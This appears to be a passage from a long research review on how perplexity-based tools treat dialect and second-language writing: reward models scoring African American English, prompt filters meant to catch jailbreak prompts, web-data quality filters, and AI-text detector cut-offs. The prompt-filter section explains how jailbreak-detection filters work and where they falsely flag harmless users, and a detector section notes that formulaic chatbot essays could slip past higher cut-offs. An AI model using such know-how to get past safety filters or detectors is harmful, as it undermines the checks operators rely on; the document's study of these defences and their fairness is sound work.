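When people write both versions, the models as a group no longer show a strong preference for standard English. The type of reward model may be part of the reason. Five of the 17 are chatbots that developers tuned directly on preference data, without building a separate reward model. For these, the reward is how much tuning raised a text's probability. Four of the five favoured AAE on the human-written pairs, three of them more strongly than any other model. The remaining 12 models had an average effect size of only 0.02. All 17 scored these texts without a prompt, which is an unusual task for a reward model, so the result doesn't prove that they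 treat AAE fairly.

The researchers also tested whether writing the prompt in AAE narrows the gap between the scores of standard English and AAE answers. It made little difference, and all 17 models still scored the standard English answer higher. The average effect size was 0.57, compared with 0.62 when the prompt was in standard English. This test used only machine-translated text, so its odd spellings may have contributed to the gap.

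A preference for replying in standard English can be reasonable. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAE speakers rated a chatbot that used AAE as less trustworthy than one that used standard English. Choosing a worse answer because the user wrote in AAE is much harder to defend.

### How much harder AAE is to predict

Reward models might give AAE lower scores because language models predict it less accurately. Yang found the large perplexity gap between AAE tweets and their standard rewrites in this same collection of 2,019 tweets.

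In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, six language models with 14 to 70 billion parameters continued tweets by AAE speakers. Even after an opening in AAE, the standard continuation was more predictable to all six models than the AAE one. On 2,000 pairs of AAE and standard English texts, the models' perplexity on AAE was 2.4 to 5.1 times their perplexity on standard English. These ratios may be too high, because the language model Gemini wrote the standard versions, and model-written text tends to be predictable.

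AAE also makes models less certain about the next token. Yang found that average entropy, in the strict sense that doesn't depend on which token the writer chose, was higher for the AAE version in 93.0% of pairs.

That figure was the same when the models read text one character at a time. They were also still less accurate on reasoning questions in AAE, though the gap grew for five of the nine models tested and shrank for four. However, the models were trained on ordinary tokens, so the test doesn't rule out an effect of the tokeniser during training.

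Yang also calculated how training on each text would change a model's parameters. On a scale where 1 means identical changes, the AAE and standard versions of a question had a similarity of 0.35, while two unrelated questions in standard English scored 0.57. What a model learns from standard text may therefore carry over poorly to AAE, even when the content is the same.

### Yang's two reward tests

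Yang tested ten other reward models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Each scored 1,200 reasoning questions in both dialects, with the same correct answer after both versions of a question. Eight models gave the two versions significantly different scores, with five favouring the standard version and three the AAE version. The largest effect size works out to about 0.4.

The direction also changed with the task:

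| Task | Average reward for the standard version minus the AAE version |
|---|---|
| Programming | +0.43 |
| Mathematics | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Logic | −0.08 |
| Planning | −0.14 |

These effects are small, at most a quarter of a standard deviation. Reward models also use very different scales, so the ones with the widest range of scores influence the averages most.

This test can't predict how a reward model would change a chatbot, because it varies the dialect of the question but not of the answer. During training, the reward model scores different answers to the same question. If an AAE question lowers every answer's score by the same amount, their ranking stays the same and the penalty has no effect.

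In the other test, Yang had reward models score single tokens as answers to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever. Some tokens, such as "wanna" and "lil", appeared only in dialect texts, and others, such as "Calculate" and "regardless", only in standard ones. The dialect tokens scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on average. None of these examples is a sensible answer, so the result is of little use for judging how the models treat real writing, but it is evidence against the idea that they simply penalise dialect vocabulary.

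### Does higher perplexity cause the lower reward?

The higher perplexity of AAE is well established, but studies have found consistently lower rewards only for machine-translated AAE. Mire and colleagues didn't measure perplexity, and Yang measured it but didn't relate it to the rewards, so neither tested whether perplexity causes the lower rewards.

Perplexity could explain the results on machine-translated answers, since all 17 models favoured the version that was probably more predictable. This explanation would also fit the evidence that some model judges favour predictable text.

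The tweets are the best evidence against a simple version of this explanation. They make up 85% of the human-written pairs that Mire and colleagues used, and the AAE tweet nearly always had the higher perplexity in Yang's tests. If higher perplexity reliably lowered rewards, most reward models should have favoured the standard versions, but only six of the 17 did. Yang's tests didn't measure perplexity with the reward models themselves, but such a large and consistent gap would probably appear in most language models.

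Yang's reasoning questions give similar evidence. The AAE version had higher perplexity in 96% of pairs, yet the average reward was higher for AAE in logic and planning. In a related test of language models' accuracy on the questions, deleting 15% of the letters from the standard version raised perplexity more than AAE did. But AAE reduced accuracy by 3.1 percentage points, while no form of random damage or translation reduced it by more than 1.2. Something about dialect besides its perplexity seems to affect how well models answer, but this doesn't show that it also affects rewards.

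A direct test would compare the gap in reward with the gap in perplexity for each pair:

reward gap = a + b × difference in log perplexity

Here b is the reward lost for each unit of log perplexity, and a is the penalty that remains when both versions are equally predictable. Suppose the average reward gap is 0.6 and the AAE versions have 2.89 times the perplexity, a difference of 1.06 in log perplexity. If b is 0.2, perplexity accounts for about 0.21 of the gap, and the other 0.39 comes from something else.

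Researchers would have to estimate b from pairs of equally good texts in standard English. In AAE pairs, a text with more dialect features is both harder to predict and easier to recognise as AAE, so researchers could mistake prejudice for an effect of perplexity. The regression in *Fairness or Fluency?* is a similar test for languages instead of dialects.

### Other possible causes

People who rate answers for preference data may look down on AAE, and a reward model trained on their choices could learn the same prejudice. Language models do show this prejudice in other tasks. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate the 2,019 tweets and their standard versions from 1 to 5 on several traits. The models rated AAE lower for intelligence, politeness and articulation, and higher for aggression. The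 gap was generally larger when the models saw both versions together.

It also grew when the prompt named the dialect. Perplexity can't easily explain this, because telling the model that a tweet is in AAE should, if anything, make its wording less surprising. Learned stereotypes explain it better. However, these models were rating traits, and a reward model can score the same tweets quite differently.

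A shortage of AAE in training data is another possible cause. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 large collections of text used to train language models and found that AAE made up as little as 0.007% of documents. Preference data also seem to contain very little. Mire and colleagues ran a dialect classifier on the public training data for 13 of their reward models. The average AAE score was between 0.05 and 0.08, compared with 0.39 for the human-written AAE texts. This range is too narrow to show whether reward models trained on more AAE treat it better.

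A shortage of AAE training data could raise perplexity and lower rewards without either causing the other. A model trained on little AAE would predict it poorly and might also score the helpfulness of AAE answers less accurately. In that case, a correlation between perplexity and reward would not show that making AAE more predictable would remove the penalty.

Translation errors could explain much of the difference between the two sets of results in *Rejected Dialects*. All the models favoured standard English when a program had produced the AAE, but not when people had written it. Separating the effect of dialect from that of clumsy translation would require AAE speakers to write natural versions of the RewardBench answers. Researchers could also score standard answers with random spelling errors that raise perplexity as much as AAE does. If those answers lost as much reward as the AAE versions,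 the penalty would not be specific to dialect.

### What a biased reward does to a chatbot

Suppose that, before reward training, a chatbot answers an AAE prompt in AAE 30% of the time and in standard English 70% of the time. The answers are equally good, but the reward model scores the standard English ones 0.5 higher. In the standard formula for reward training, a higher β keeps the chatbot closer to its original behaviour. The formula gives an AAE share of 14% after training if β is 0.5, and 0.3% if β is 0.1.

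The effect would be much smaller for a chatbot that already answers almost everything in standard English. Lower accuracy on AAE prompts may matter more in that case, because if the reward model picks the worse answer more often when the user writes in AAE, training gives the chatbot poorer guidance on how to help that user. Fein and colleagues note that developers also use reward models to choose the best of several drafts and to filter training data. A biased reward model could therefore affect a chatbot's answers even without reward training.

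Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, found that training on human preferences created disparities between English dialects. This finding does not show that the disparities arose because a reward model scored dialect text lower.

Some finished chatbots lean towards standard English. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, Phi-4 chose the standard continuation of an African American English (AAE) text 59.9% of the time when asked which of two was better. Gemma-3 chose the AAE continuation 63.4% of the time, even though the standard one had lower perplexity under the same model. On a smaller test set in the same paper, however, Gemma-3 chose the AAE continuation only 42.9% of the time, which weakens the evidence that a model can prefer text to which it assigns higher perplexity.

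### Other varieties of English and second-language writing

Yang's single-token test also covered four other varieties. Reward models scored tokens from Chicano and Singaporean English about 0.4 standard deviations above standard tokens, while the differences for Appalachian and Indian English were smaller. One model strongly favoured standard tokens over Indian English ones. Yang didn't test complete questions or answers in these varieties, so their effect on rewards in ordinary use is unknown.

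There is more evidence on how well models answer questions in other varieties. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) tested models on Chicano English rewordings of questions they had answered correctly in standard English. The models got between 5% and 11% of the reworded questions wrong on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but less than 1% wrong on a science test. Some of these errors may have nothing to do with dialect, because the models started with a perfect score and any rewording could only lower it.

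British English could help separate the effects of perplexity from those of prejudice, because it is less predictable to language models than American English but carries little stigma. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, compared 1,813 pairs of British and American forms, including spelling and vocabulary. All ten models they tested found the British forms harder to predict, even when both forms had the same number of tokens. American forms also made up 80.9% of the matches for these pairs in public datasets for preference, reward and safety training. Nayeem and Rafiei didn't measure rewards, but if reward models gave lower scores to otherwise identical answers with British spelling, prejudice would be an unlikely explanation.

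The recent evidence on second-language writers comes from models that grade or rate text. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) used an open model to score TOEFL essays and compared essays that human examiners had placed in the same score band. Relative to the band average, the model gave the lowest scores to writers from the three East Asian language groups, while writers from the four European language groups scored close to the average or above it. Each band covers a range of ability, so some of the gap could reflect real differences in quality within a band.

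Models can also rate second-language writing much as people do. In *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (2026), six models and native Japanese raters all gave lower ratings to texts by second-language writers. The biggest drop was in fluency, which is reasonable if the texts contained mistakes. But the ratings for competence and warmth were lower too, although only the language of the texts identified the writers as non-native. If people who label preference data react the same way, a reward model could learn to penalise second-language writing whether or not the text is hard to predict.

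## Filters that treat surprising text as suspect

Perplexity filters penalise surprising text directly. Some screen the prompts that people send to chatbots, and others select web pages for training sets.

### How a prompt filter works

A prompt filter uses a reference model to measure the perplexity of each message before the chatbot answers. If the perplexity is above a cut-off, the filter blocks the message or passes it to another check. It is mainly meant to catch computer-generated gibberish. A whole-text filter calculates one perplexity for the message. A windowed filter scores short stretches separately and flags the message if any stretch is above the cut-off.

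Measuring perplexity over short windows makes a filter more sensitive to a brief change of language. Suppose a 100-token English request contains a ten-token quotation in Yoruba. If surprisal averages 3.0 per token in the English and 8.0 in the quotation, it averages 3.5 over the whole message, a perplexity of about 33. A window covering only the quotation has a perplexity of about 3,000. With a cut-off of 1,000, only the windowed filter would flag the message.

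### The first tests

Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, used GPT-2 to score nearly 175,000 ordinary prompts from seven sources. Some had ten times the perplexity of the attack prompts. High-scoring prompts included single words and short phrases, particularly those with non-English words, mathematics, code, misspellings or unusual symbols. The researchers concluded that filtering on perplexity alone would risk many false positives, though they gave no rate.

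Part of the problem was missing context, since a reply such as "continue" makes sense in a conversation but looks odd alone. GPT-2 also could not give some one-word replies a perplexity. Alon and Kamfonas trained a classifier on both perplexity and length because the attacks were long and many of the high-scoring ordinary prompts were very short. Its F2 score, which reflects both attacks caught and false alarms but gives more weight to attacks caught, was 94.2%, compared with 87.2% for the best simple cut-off. The classifier should help people who send short replies, but probably not people who write long messages in dialect.

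In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) measured false positives on ordinary instructions from the AlpacaEval benchmark. They set each filter's cut-off at the highest perplexity in a standard set of harmful requests that contained no gibberish. The table gives the percentage of ordinary instructions that each filter flagged.

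| Reference model | Whole prompt (%) | Ten-token windows (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 11.1 | 14.8 |
| Falcon-Instruct | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| Guanaco | 5.7 | 16.2 |
| ChatGLM | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| MPT-Chat | 7.6 | 7.1 |
| Average | 6.3 | 8.9 |

Changing the reference model changed the whole-prompt rate fourfold on the same instructions. Jain and colleagues called perplexity filtering "heavy-handed" when used alone and suggested using a flag to trigger further checks instead of discarding the prompt.

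### Prompt filters in 2025 and 2026

In *SelfGrader* (2026), a perplexity filter protecting Llama-3-8B-Instruct flagged 0.62% of AlpacaEval prompts, about a tenth of the 2023 average. It flagged none from three other benchmarks, which covered school mathematics, programming and harmless requests that chatbots often refuse. The lower rate on AlpacaEval probably comes from the filter's settings, since the 2023 average came from the same benchmark.

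NVIDIA's software library includes a filter that checks the perplexity of the beginning and end of any message longer than 20 words. The default cut-off is 1,845.65, the second-lowest value among 50 attack prompts. NVIDIA reports a false positive rate of 0.04% on its own collection of harmless prompts. But it intends the filter only for English and warns of "significantly more false positives on non-English text, including code".

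A cut-off that high probably lets most African American English (AAE) through. At the median ratio Yang found for tweets, an AAE message would exceed it only if the standard English version had a perplexity above about 640. A filter is more likely to flag AAE if its cut-off is lower or if it scores a short stretch of text containing several dialect spellings.

According to NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.library.jailbreak_detection.heuristics.checks*, the library also has a check that divides a message's length by its perplexity and flags a high result. Unlike the other check, this one is more likely to flag the more predictable of two equally long messages. It could flag someone who pastes in a long, formulaic document, while the other could flag someone who mixes languages.

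NVIDIA's tutorial presents these checks as a faster, less compute-intensive alternative to asking a language model whether each prompt is safe. But if the operator treats a flag as final, no second check can correct a mistake.

Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that one cut-off may not suit every topic, since code, web addresses and mathematics can have naturally high perplexity. The zero rates in *SelfGrader* don't rule this out, because benchmark programming tasks are tidy, whereas a user may paste in a broken script or a page of error messages.

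Some researchers have moved away from a single score. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* describes a method that looks for suspicious tokens and takes neighbouring tokens into account. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, look for a sustained rise in entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next token. They measure a baseline on the operator's instructions to the chatbot, then track entropy in the user's message against it.

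This method should tolerate one foreign name or spelling mistake, because an isolated spike doesn't count. It could still disadvantage dialect speakers, because operators usually write their instructions in standard English and Yang found that AAE raises entropy as well as perplexity. A message written entirely in AAE might therefore look like a sustained rise, though nobody appears to have tested this.

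### Which harmless messages are at risk

The table separates evidence that a harmless input has high perplexity from evidence of how often filters flag it.

| Harmless input | Evidence of high perplexity | Known false positive rate for prompt filters |
|---|---|---|
| Very short messages | Observed under GPT-2 | None, but NVIDIA's beginning-and-end check skips them |
| Misspelt English | Observed under GPT-2 | None |
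| Code | Observed under GPT-2 | 0% on one set of programming tasks |
| Languages other than English | Observed under GPT-2 | None, but NVIDIA expects more errors |
| AAE | Measured in paired texts | None |
| Second-language writing | Higher than native writing in Czech, lower in one English sample | None |
| Mixed languages | Inferred from the effect of non-English words | None |
| Languages with little training data | Inferred from the shortage of data | None |

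No published study appears to measure a deployed prompt filter's false positives by user group. Measuring them would require harmless messages from real users, including dialect speakers, language learners at several levels and people who mix languages. Everyone should do the same tasks, so that a difference in topic doesn't look like a difference in language. Researchers would then run the filter with the reference model and cut-off it uses in deployment, and report the false-positive rate for each group.

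*Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (2026) tests a different kind of filter on prompts machine-translated from English into Russian, Chinese and Arabic. That is a reasonable way to test whether a filter works across languages, but translated prompts would be a poor substitute for messages from real users because they lack those users' spelling, borrowed words and mistakes.

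The same paper treats a false positive rate of 1% or less as the relevant range for deployed systems. Researchers would need about 2,300 messages per group, each from a different person, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a 1% rate in one group and a 2% rate in another at the usual 5% significance level. They should also report how many users receive at least one flag. At a 1% rate, someone who sends 50 messages has a 39% chance of receiving at least one flag if the errors are independent.

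A second experiment could isolate the effect of wording. Dialect speakers and language learners would write requests in their own words, and editors would produce standard versions with the same meaning. If the filter flagged the originals more often, the wording rather than the task would be responsible.

### Ranking web pages by their resemblance to Wikipedia

Data filters work on a much larger scale, and the writers of the filtered text don't learn the result. *CCNet* (Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues, 2019) describes an influential method for processing Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The software removes duplicate paragraphs, identifies each page's language and scores the page with a small model that was trained on Wikipedia and predicts each token from the previous four. The software then divides each language's pages into three equal groups, called head, middle and tail,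 in order of rising perplexity.

The score measures resemblance to Wikipedia. Well-written journalism tended to end up in the low-perplexity head, while lists of keywords had high perplexity. But the high-perplexity tail also contained valid text, such as blog comments that resembled speech and forum posts full of specialist jargon. The researchers chose not to delete anything by score, because some of the text in the tail could be useful. Other developers can discard the tail, or keep only the head.

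The team trained numerical representations of words on each English group and tested them on analogies. Accuracy was 77.9% for the head and 62.0% for the tail. This supports using the perplexity ranking to remove bad text, but analogy tests probably reward the standard vocabulary that is also common in Wikipedia.

Wenzek and colleagues used a different cut-off for each language because perplexity was distributed differently in each. They suspected that these differences came from the size of each Wikipedia rather than the quality of the web pages. The Gujarati model, for example, had about one forty-fifth as much training text as the English one. A single cut-off could therefore penalise a language for having a small Wikipedia.

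### How classifier-based filters differ

Other quality filters learn to separate a reference collection from ordinary web pages. The filter for GPT-3 used Wikipedia, books and popular web articles as its good examples and random pages from Common Crawl as its bad ones. In simplified form, such a classifier estimates:

score = log p(text | reference collection) − log p(text | ordinary web) + constant

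A perplexity filter uses only the first probability and averages it over the tokens. An article about an obscure composer may have high perplexity because it contains many surprising names. The classifier can still give it a good score if its wording is more common in the reference collection than on the rest of the web.

The two approaches therefore favour different pages, even when both use Wikipedia. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) compared ten filters on pages from 10.3 million websites, grouped into 50 topics. Average scores by topic from a Wikipedia perplexity filter and a Wikipedia classifier had a correlation of only 0.38. The perplexity filter's averages had a correlation of 0.86 with those from a program that identifies English.

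That similarity suggests that the perplexity filter may reject pages that mix languages. When Lucy and colleagues examined pages with low English scores, they found that some switched between languages or included translations, and that the software had wrongly given others low scores because of foreign names. They did not measure how often the perplexity filter rejected mixed-language pages.

### Whose writing quality filters remove

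In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt GPT-3's classifier and applied it to 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high school newspapers. Schools in wealthier, more educated and more urban areas received higher scores. Each difference remained when the researchers controlled for the other factors and for school size.

Each effect was modest, but they add up. Doubling local home values raised a school's average score by about one percentage point, as did a 17-point rise in the share of adults with degrees. The regression implies a gap of about 11 points between a school in a wholly urban county and an otherwise similar one in a wholly rural county, if home values in the urban area are also four times as high and 50% of its adults have degrees, compared with 20% in the rural area. But all the factors together explained only 14% of the variation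 between schools.

Topic mattered more to the filter's scores than background did. Among opinion pieces, articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than articles about food. The filter also scored 12,100 TOEFL essays, and the essay question predicted their scores far better than the examiners' marks did. Second-language writers could therefore gain or lose more from the assigned subject than from their command of English. These scores do not measure perplexity, and the neighbourhood figures describe the schools' surroundings, not the individual writers.

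Lucy and colleagues found a small link between occupational prestige and the scores of all five model-based quality filters, including the perplexity filter. When they simulated removing the 10% of pages with the highest perplexity, jewellery designers lost 17% of theirs. Shopping pages also did badly, perhaps because they consist largely of product names. However, all the filters generally scored individuals' pages higher than organisations' pages, so they don't simply reward professional writing.

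The largest measured loss of dialect text came from a filter that doesn't use perplexity. C4, a large collection of web text, excludes any page containing a word from a list of supposedly offensive terms. According to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), this filter removed 42% of documents that a classifier identified as African American English and 32% of those it associated with Hispanic writers, compared with 6.2% of those it associated with white writers.

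Later counts by Deas and colleagues imply a similar loss. C4 contains 37% fewer documents labelled as AAE than a version not filtered with the word list, but only 8% fewer documents overall. Both studies used a dialect classifier that was trained on tweets and makes many mistakes on web pages. When AAE speakers checked samples of the documents it had labelled as AAE, they found features of the dialect in fewer than half. So some of the lost documents were probably lists of search terms or musicians' names.

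Deas and colleagues also tested 16 automated filters on equal numbers of AAE and standard English texts from a lightly filtered collection. Thirteen were more likely to remove the AAE texts. One of the 16 was a perplexity filter trained on Wikipedia. The others included toxicity classifiers, language identifiers and language models prompted to rate quality, so the overall pattern isn't evidence about perplexity in particular. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as an example of good text, so a formal reference collection doesn't always put AAE at a disadvantage.

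### Can filtering make a dialect more surprising?

These losses could feed on themselves in three steps:

1. A filter removes a larger share of dialect text than of standard text.
2. The next model sees less of the dialect in training and finds it more surprising.
3. Developers use that model to filter new data, and it removes even more dialect text.

Researchers have shown that some filters remove more dialect text than other text, though the clearest figures are for a filter that uses a word list. Such filtering very plausibly raises the surprisal of dialect text under the next model trained on the data, and a simple counting model gives a rough estimate of the effect. If a filter removes 42% of the uses of a rare dialect form and 6.2% of everything else, the form's probability falls to about 62% of its previous value, which raises its surprisal by 0.48 nats. If such forms make up a fifth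 of a text's tokens, the text's perplexity rises by about 10%.

That is small compared with the nearly threefold gap between AAE and standard English tweets, so this one word list is unlikely to explain much of it. However, modern models do more than count, and can learn about a dialect from related text. The quality of the remaining text also matters. AAE speakers judged that 51% of the C4 texts with AAE features were unlikely to have been written by native speakers, and some were corporate marketing. A model trained on these texts may learn an imitation of the dialect.

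There is little evidence for the final step, and some filters can't produce it. A word list removes the same words whatever the next model has learned. A model trained only on Wikipedia doesn't change when developers filter the rest of the web, and NVIDIA's prompt filter still uses a model from the GPT-2 family. Each crawl also brings in new dialect text, so if a filter removes the same share every time, dialect remains under-represented but the loss doesn't grow.

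A loop is more plausible when a recent language model helps choose the data. FineWeb-Edu's developers, for example, had a Llama 3 model rate pages for educational value and trained their filter on its ratings. Deas and colleagues labelled only 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu's documents as AAE, compared with about 0.03% in a sample of the more general FineWeb. But a collection of educational pages would probably contain little AAE even if the ratings were fair.

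To test the whole loop, researchers could train two otherwise identical models, one with the dialect text that the filter removed and one without it. They would compare the models' perplexity on new writing by dialect speakers, then use each model to filter the same fresh crawl. If the model trained on less dialect text removed more of it, the researchers could train another generation on the filtered crawls and check whether the loss of dialect text grew or levelled off.

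## Technical remedies and where each moves the errors

Engineers can reduce false flags by changing a detector's cut-off, withholding some verdicts or retraining the model, and similar corrections exist for graders. These changes may instead harm other honest writers or the institutions that want to catch AI text. Smirnov argues that for formal prose such changes only move the errors, and calls formal prose "the one case no intervention protects". Watermarks and writing records don't depend on style, but they also have gaps.

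### One strict cut-off

The simplest remedy is to flag fewer texts by calibrating the detector to a stricter cut-off. A method called conformal prediction adds a guarantee. For each new text, the software counts how many of the m human texts in the calibration collection score at least as high:

p = (1 + count) / (m + 1)

If 4 of 999 human texts score at least as high as a new essay, the essay's p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.5%, and a detector with a 1% limit flags it. If new human texts come from the same mix of writing as those 999, the chance of falsely flagging one is at most 1%.

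Limiting false positives makes detectors miss more AI text. Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Bounding False Positives*, found that a single conformal cut-off for all text lengths let most AI text through, and that separate cut-offs for each range of lengths caught some of what it missed. The amount missed also depends on the detector. Li and colleagues set several detectors to flag 1% of human texts and tested them on text from four newer AI models. Their own detector, MELD, still caught 99.7% of the AI text, but Fast-DetectGPT caught 17.0% and Binoculars 0.6%, less than the 1% that random flagging would catch. In the Chicago audit, according to Kirichenko, only one commercial detector kept detecting AI text when the false positive rate was capped at 0.5%.

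The guarantee also applies only to the calibration pool as a whole. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, calibrated a log-likelihood detector on a pool of Wikipedia articles, news and product reviews. For 50-token passages, a cut-off meant to flag 5% of human writing flagged 13.2% of the Wikipedia text and 0.8% of the news. If second-language writers make up a small part of the calibration pool, their false positive rate could be just as far above the target without anyone noticing.

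### Cut-offs by group

A separate cut-off for each group of writers can remove the difference in how often their honest work is wrongly flagged. In an invented example, honest essays by group A average 0 on the detector, and honest essays by group B average 1.5 because B's prose is more typical. AI essays average 3, whichever group submits them. Each set of scores follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

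| Cut-off | Honest A essays flagged | Honest B essays flagged | AI essays caught in A | AI essays caught in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 for everyone | 1% | 20% | 75% | 75% |
| 3.83 for everyone | under 0.01% | 1% | 20% | 20% |
| 2.33 for A, 3.83 for B | 1% | 1% | 75% | 20% |

The strict single cut-off lowers the false positive rate for B writers to 1%, but the detector then misses four in five AI essays. B writers still receive nearly all the false flags. An honest B writer is 20 times as likely as an honest A writer to be flagged at the lower cut-off, and about 150 times as likely at the higher one.

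Separate cut-offs give honest writers in both groups the same risk of being wrongly flagged, but the detector now catches 75% of the AI essays from A and only 20% of those from B. The gap would close only if AI essays submitted by B also scored 1.5 higher. In *Group-Aware Threshold Adaptation for Fair Classification*, Jang, Shi and Wang (2021) prove more generally that when group cut-offs equalise one error rate, the groups can still differ in the other, by an amount limited by how far apart their score distributions are.

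The operator also has to know which group each writer belongs to. Jang and colleagues note that a single cut-off avoids this need but is somewhat less fair and less accurate. Software could guess the group from the text. If it mistook one in ten honest B writers for members of A, and these mistakes were unrelated to the writers' scores, B's false positive rate would be about 3% instead of 1%.

If an institution asks writers to declare their group, a member of A who plans to submit an AI essay could claim to belong to B and cut the chance of detection from 75% to 20%. To prevent this, the institution would have to demand proof of first language or disability from people it has no reason to suspect.

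Group cut-offs may also be illegal in some settings. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from using different cut-off scores on employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Courts would have to decide whether an AI-text detector counts as such a test. First language isn't on the list, but it is often linked to national origin. A single cut-off also carries legal risk if it disadvantages one of these groups in practice.

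The main experiment with group cut-offs avoids these questions by grouping texts instead of people. *Group-Adaptive Threshold Optimization for Robust AI-Generated Text Detection* (Jung, Fuertes-Panizo and colleagues, 2025) divides texts into 60 subgroups by length, formality, positive or negative sentiment and a personality type that software inferred from the writing. Its program, FairOPT, starts with the same cut-off for every subgroup, then adjusts each subgroup's cut-off until accuracy and fairness both meet set targets.

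With a cut-off of 0.5 for everyone, the highest and lowest subgroup false positive rates differed by 95 percentage points, averaged over nine detectors. FairOPT reduced this gap to 43 points, while average accuracy fell from 63.8% to 63.4%. Guessing would give 50%, so the detectors were already poor, although another table in the paper gives accuracies near 90%.

The experiment doesn't establish that varying the cut-offs between subgroups helped, because raising a single cut-off for everyone would also have reduced false positives, and with them the gap. In a version with 15 subgroups, FairOPT set every cut-off between 0.97 and 1, whereas the single cut-offs used for comparison were 0.5 and 0.29. A single cut-off of about 0.98 would have been a fairer comparison. Jung and colleagues had no subgroups for second-language or dialect writers.

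Cut-offs are also harder to set for small groups, because the operator needs enough human texts from each. When Janga and Zhan calibrated a log-likelihood detector on random sets of 100 human passages, a cut-off meant to flag 5% of human text flagged between 1.9% and 9.8% in 95% of trials. With 1,500 passages, the range narrowed to between 4.3% and 6.0%. The 60 subgroups in the FairOPT experiment had an average of about 160 human texts each for setting the cut-offs. A university with 30 essays by speakers of a particular language could not set a reliable cut-off for them.

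### Cut-offs by style

Group membership may be the wrong basis for a cut-off. Any author can write formally or follow a rigid template, as Kirichenko points out. In the Wordvice study by Park and colleagues, editing changed a manuscript's detector scores even though its author stayed the same. A cut-off based on the text would adapt to such changes without requiring writers to declare anything about themselves.

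The simplest version uses a different cut-off for each subject area or type of text. *READER* (2026) reports that most existing detectors are less accurate with a single cut-off than with domain-specific ones. However, the researchers chose both kinds of cut-off to give the best result on the test texts themselves, so the benefit would probably be smaller in ordinary use, where the answers are unknown.

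*MoSEs* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calculates a separate cut-off for each text. It finds similar texts in a reference collection labelled as human or AI, then sets the cut-off from the new text's length, meaning, predictability, repetition and vocabulary range. In the simpler of two versions, a more predictable text generally gets a higher cut-off, which is the adjustment formal writers need.

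The better version raised the average accuracy of Fast-DetectGPT from 85.6% to 94.1% on debates, news, stories and scientific writing. The method also helped with kinds of text missing from the reference collection. The accuracy of another detector, Lastde, rose from 75.0% to 86.0% on very short stories and from 84.5% to 90.5% on Wikipedia passages.

Nearly all of this improvement came from calculating the cut-off from the text's features rather than from matching texts by style. Without the matching step, average accuracy with Lastde was 94.50%, compared with 94.75% for the full method and 83.9% for a fixed cut-off. The program learns that calculation from labelled AI and human texts, so it is in effect a second trained classifier and may fail on AI models that write differently. It did work on GLM-130B, which was not in the reference collection, but that model and the two in the collection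 are all several generations old.

Wu and colleagues report accuracy and F1, a related measure, but no false positive rates, and they didn't test second-language or dialect writing. Their results therefore don't show which honest writers benefit. A higher cut-off for predictable prose also protects AI text in the same style, so someone could evade detection more easily by asking a chatbot for a formulaic essay.

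### Withholding a verdict on short texts

Short texts need separate treatment because their scores vary more. Janga and Zhan derive a formula for what happens when an operator sets a cut-off on texts of n₀ tokens and applies it to texts of n tokens:

false positive rate = 1 − Φ(z × √(n/n₀))

Here Φ is the cumulative probability of a standard bell curve, and z is 2.33 for an intended rate of 1%. The rate rises to 5.0% at half the original length and to 12.2% at a quarter of it.

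The formula assumes that the average score of human text doesn't change with length. This holds for Binoculars, where a cut-off set at 200 tokens to flag 5% of human passages flagged 29.4% of them at 10 tokens. It doesn't hold for log-likelihood, because the opening words of a text are hard to predict. Very short human passages therefore look less like AI text, and the same procedure flagged only 1.0% of them. In that case, using the long-text cut-off leads to missed AI text instead of false accusations.

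Setting a separate cut-off for each passage length keeps the false positive rate close to its target. Across three detectors and six lengths from 10 to 200 tokens, the average rate was always within 0.1 percentage points of the 5% target. But the detectors still miss many AI passages, especially short ones, which contain less evidence. At a 5% false positive rate, Binoculars, the best of the three, caught 10.5% of AI passages at 10 tokens and 59.1% at 200.

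Janga and Zhan therefore add an abstention rule. The system gives no verdict at a given length if even a favourable estimate of its detection rate is below a chosen minimum. The table shows how many of the 18 combinations of detector and length remain in use.

| Minimum detection rate | Combinations that still give verdicts |
|---|---|
| 30% | 3 of 18 (all three detectors at 200 tokens) |
| 50% | 1 of 18 (Binoculars at 200 tokens) |
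| 80% | None |

Even the most lenient setting would leave every tested length below 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, without a verdict. The researchers estimate that the log-likelihood detector would need about 1,100 tokens, or about 800 words, to catch 80% of AI text. An institution that followed such a rule would judge term papers but not short exam answers or most cover letters, so it would miss AI text in those formats. A better detector would leave fewer lengths without a verdict, and the test included no trained classifiers.

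A fixed minimum length, such as Turnitin's 300 words, is a cruder version of the same idea. It prevents verdicts based on too little text but doesn't account for how well the detector works on longer texts. An abstention rule does, provided the operator has tested it on the kind of AI text people actually submit. In the same experiment, the log-likelihood detector caught 61.1% of 200-token passages by a Llama model but only 11.5% of those by a Mistral model, so an average detection rate can be misleading.

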